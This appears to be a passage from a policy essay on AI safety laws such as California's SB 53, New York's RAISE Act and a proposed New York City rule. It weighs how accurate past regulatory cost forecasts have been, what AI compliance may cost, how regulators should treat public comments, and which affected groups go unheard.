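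The warning about conflicting state rules has become weaker. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* predicted a patchwork of state laws if Congress did not act. In October 2025, California's SB 53 (also called TFAIA) and New York's RAISE Act differed in whom they covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). New York counted a developer as large if it had spent $100 million on computing power, and California if it had $500 million in annual revenue. By January 2026 both laws used the revenue test, and the Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) called their scopes identical.

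The deadlines for reporting most incidents still differ, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Having to meet the shorter deadline is a burden, but the laws don't conflict, because a developer that reports within 72 hours complies with both. They would conflict if one made a developer publish a document that the other made it keep secret.

The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers' lawyers will have to judge which parts of their protocols and test results they can withhold as trade secrets under SB 53. A developer that still objects on those grounds should identify something the law would make it publish unredacted.

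### How accurate cost forecasts have been

AI rules are too new to have much of a record, but researchers have checked old cost forecasts for environmental and workplace safety rules. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared what government agencies expected 28 rules to cost with later estimates of the actual cost. The agencies' forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

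According to an earlier draft, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), the researchers searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts to find rules with both an agency forecast and a detailed later study, usually by an outsider. They generally counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it. The sample wasn't random, because it could include only rules that someone had chosen to study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which made many of the forecasts, paid for part of the research.

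A rule's total cost is the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, times the number of units. For federal rules, the agencies overestimated the unit cost about as often as they underestimated it. They overestimated total costs largely because the rules removed less pollution than expected. Sometimes this happened because companies didn't comply. When a rule removed less pollution than expected, the public also got less benefit than the agency had promised.

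The total cost of outside audits is the price of one audit multiplied by the number of models that need one. A developer could be right about the price and still overstate the total by assuming that every minor update counts as a new model.

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) doubts that agencies are biased at all. Forecasts can be right on average and still be too high most of the time. Suppose a rule has a 75% chance of costing $60 million and a 25% chance of costing $220 million. The average cost is $100 million, so an agency that forecasts $100 million has no bias, but it will overestimate the cost three times out of four.

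Simpson, an EPA economist, found only 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes that he could test statistically. They did not show a bias, but a test on so few pairs could easily have missed one. He also cites a 2005 White House review of 40 rules with comparable figures, in which 16 forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. His main complaint is that the forecasts are inaccurate, whether too high or too low.

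Companies have a worse record than agencies at forecasting what rules will cost. In a 1980 study that Simpson describes, industry overestimated the capital costs of four out of five EPA rules, and the agency overestimated three. In a 1997 study of 12 rules by Hart Hodges, which focused on industry forecasts, every forecast was too high, and 11 were more than double the later estimate of the cost. But Harrington and his co-authors point out that some of the later estimates in that research were also forecasts.

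A lawmaker should discount a company's figure more than an agency's, but the two are rarely independent, because agencies get much of their data from industry. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) explains that companies also have a strong reason to complain when an agency's estimate is too low, while hardly anyone has as strong a reason to complain when it is too high.

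### Sulfur dioxide allowances

The best-known example of an overestimated cost comes from the US acid rain program, which Congress created in 1990. Power plants needed an allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and they could trade allowances. In theory, the price of an allowance equals the cost of removing one more ton.

In 1997 the head of the EPA, Carol Browner, testified that industry had initially predicted sulfur dioxide allowances would sell for about $1,500 and that they were selling for less than $100. Public Utilities Fortnightly disputed her account of the forecasts. The table compares several early estimates with what happened. Its figures come from EPA's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009), *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) and *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (Smith, Platt and Ellerman, 1998).

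| What was forecast | Predicted, per ton | Actual, per ton | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowance price, 1995–1999 | $250–500 | $100–200, with a low of $65 in 1996 | EPA |
| Allowance price from 2000 | $500–1,000 | Mostly below $200 until the end of 2003 | EPA |
| Allowance price in 1995, as the power industry's research institute forecast it in 1993 | $273 | $105 on average in 1995–96 | Montero and Ellerman |
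| Average cost under the full limits | $225–500 | $185–220, as estimated in 1998 | Smith and colleagues |

Prices were therefore well below the forecasts, but the average cost was only slightly below the early range, so Browner's comparison greatly exaggerated the error. Prices and the average cost differ partly because a company that has already built a scrubber, which removes sulfur from smoke, will sell its spare allowances for less than the scrubber cost.

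Montero and Ellerman attribute 60% of the gap between $273 and the actual price to cheap low-sulfur coal from the western United States. They attribute another 27% to decisions that companies couldn't reverse. Some companies had expected the high prices that were forecast, so they had built scrubbers or signed long coal contracts, and the resulting surplus of allowances pushed the price down.

Western coal had become cheaper mainly because Congress had deregulated the railroads years earlier. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) credits that deregulation with about a third of the early emission cuts. Other new rules may not benefit from a similar unrelated change.

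Prices also briefly reached about $1,600 in December 2005, mainly because the EPA had adopted much stricter limits and partly because hurricanes had disrupted natural gas supplies. Anyone who checked the forecasts that month could have concluded that $1,500 had been a good guess.

The forecasts of the program's benefits were much further off. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, some early studies expected benefits to roughly equal costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59–116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5–2 billion, mostly because cleaner air prevented far more deaths and illness than expected. A council that spends months disputing a developer's cost estimate may be neglecting greater uncertainty about the benefits.

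### Why costs fall, and when they don't

Companies often find a cheaper way to comply once they have to. Fraas and his co-authors examined studies of 13 EPA rules and found that, for nearly 70% of them, companies complied in ways that differed substantially from what the agency had expected. A company has little reason to search for the cheapest method before a rule passes, so even a company that forecasts its costs honestly may overestimate them.

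In the 1970s, officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers adapted, and only three cows had to be destroyed. When governments restricted CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, carmakers switched their air conditioners to a coolant that nobody could produce commercially at the time of the EPA's first forecast.

Time to prepare can also lower the cost of a rule. Industry looked for alternatives to CFCs during the two years it took to prepare the rule, so an immediate rule might have cost nearly as much as forecast. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, which gives developers and auditors a similar period to prepare.

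Costs don't fall if the expected technology or suppliers fail to appear. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) describes a rule that required fuel companies to use more biofuel. In 2013 the price of the credits they needed exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%, partly because advanced biofuels were slow to develop. But across 34 comparisons, Morgenstern found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

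Audits of AI models could turn out like the biofuel rule if there are too few qualified auditors by 2028. The trade association NetChoice has a commercial reason to warn of a shortage, but a regulator can check the warning by counting the firms willing to bid and asking what they would charge.

### What AI rules may cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the rules for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, made deliberately cautious assumptions. Five people would work full time for three months on each model at San Francisco salaries, and the developer would pay for a second outside evaluation after failing the first. But the estimate was based on a draft from the European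 Parliament, and the final Act is different.

*Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, estimates that a developer would need between 1,070 and 2,810 hours to comply with the RAISE Act in the first year. Five people working for three months is about 2,500 hours, so a critic of AI regulation and a group sympathetic to it estimated similar amounts of work, although one counted per company and the other per model. At $150 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $420,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any developer large enough to fall under the law's main duties. That figure leaves out other burdens, such as delay.

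AEI got its hours by asking language models to read the Act and estimate the work. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, used the same method on a Commerce Department reporting rule. The department had expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 each, which three trade associations called far too low. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concluded that official estimates are probably too low, but ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, and none of the models had access to a developer's time records. The department never finished the rule, so there is no way to check which estimate was closest.

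Small changes in assumptions can also change a cost estimate a lot. Rinehart calculates that a 120-hour privacy assessment in California costs a business $6,768 at the official wage but $17,760 at a consultant's rate.

Some of the larger European figures are for different duties, which apply to high-risk products such as hiring software. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, which technology companies help to fund, warned that complying with these duties could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one product. It drew on figures from CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had studied the costs for the European Commission. CEPS (2021) replied that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and that only a company without one would face these costs.

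The top of that range plus a year's maintenance comes to about €400,000, so the two sides mainly disagree about how many companies would have to set up the system from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the system out of their estimate because most companies already had one. A regulator could settle how many do with a survey. More recently, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, put the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000.

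Lawmakers can now ask developers for the actual costs of SB 53 instead of forecasts. The law has been in force since January 2026, so large developers should know how many hours they have spent on it, but it doesn't require them to disclose those hours. California will publish its first official summary of safety incidents in 2027, but the data will be anonymized and aggregated, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), and incident counts don't show what compliance costs. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) recommends planning how to collect cost data when a government adopts a rule. A council could do this by requiring developers to report their compliance hours each year.

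Experience so far counts against the claim that such rules are impossible to follow. When Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the EU's code of practice, Gounardes and Bores (2025), the sponsors of the RAISE Act, wrote in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that this claim "was always a lie." They had a point, since a company is unlikely to sign rules it thinks it can't follow. But signing doesn't show that compliance is cheap, and Meta did not sign.

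### Why a good argument outweighs a thousand letters

US federal agencies that write binding rules must respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A significant comment is, roughly, one that would give the agency a reason to change the rule if it were correct. The agency can disagree with such a comment, but it has to explain why. It can ignore a comment that only speculates or gives no basis for its claims.

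A single unanswered objection can stop a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked a plan to cut air pollution in 23 states while the lawsuit over it continued. Critics had questioned whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and five justices thought the EPA had probably not answered them adequately. The four dissenters thought hardly anyone had raised the point clearly.

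The number of comments is much easier to manipulate. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The number does matter when the comments contain independent evidence. A regulator learns far more from 40 small companies that each submit their own audit bills than from 40 copies of the same letter.

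Under this standard, an agency can dismiss a developer's bare assertion that a clause is "unworkable," but it has to answer an objection that names the clause and documents the hours compliance would take, even if the developer is self-interested. Jared Kaplan's case against a perplexity limit would also deserve an answer, because other people can check his comparisons.

City councils and state legislatures generally have no such duty when they pass laws. New York's council could still publish each substantive objection to Menin's drafts, along with its own reply. That would help developers with good arguments and make it harder for others to keep repeating bad ones.

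### Who is missing from the discussion

Judging comments by their evidence favors whoever can afford to produce it. Harrington and his colleagues describe a study of EPA water pollution rules from the 1970s, which found that the affected industries submitted most of the comments and almost all of the detailed ones. Environmental groups wrote less often and in more general terms. Between drafts, the rules became looser and the cost estimates rose.

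Large companies and their associations often speak for small developers. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned that the RAISE Act would eventually cover every startup, because the $100 million threshold for training costs would count spending over a company's whole life. The $500 million revenue test has since removed most of that concern. But Menin's validation draft could apply to any AI product sold or used in the city, as Rijo reports. The council should ask small companies directly what an audit would cost them, and consider a threshold or a subsidy.

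Developers who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also need to speak for themselves. Meta can explain the problems of a large company, but a volunteer who adapts a model for a minority language has no policy staff, and may have no revenue to pay for an audit and no way to shut down other people's copies.

Business users could pay more if developers pass on their costs, or lose access to a model if its developer withdraws it from the city. But a bank that uses AI to approve loans may want the results of an outside audit, and may already be paying consultants to test the same model. A developer has little reason to mention that an audit could save the bank money. The council could ask banks and hospitals what they now spend on checking AI products and how much of that an audit would replace.

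The people AI systems affect have the least information about them. Someone turned down for an apartment may not know that the landlord used an algorithm to decide. At the New York hearing, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, urged the council to address harms that AI is already causing New Yorkers. If the council considers only future catastrophes, it will leave these harms out when it weighs a guardrail's benefits against its costs. EPIC has its own cause to promote, so the council should ask it for case records and complaint data, just as it asks developers for time records.

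EPIC also pointed out that when Menin asked, none of the four companies' witnesses could confirm that their employer had liability insurance for catastrophic risk. Insurers' quotes would be a good check on developers' warnings about liability, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money.

EPIC's link to Tobin-Miyaji's testimony starts almost nine hours into the recording. Rijo's transcript stopped at seven hours, during the public testimony, so his detailed account doesn't include her. Next time, the council could hear some of the public before the companies, while members and reporters are still there and can ask the developers about what they heard.
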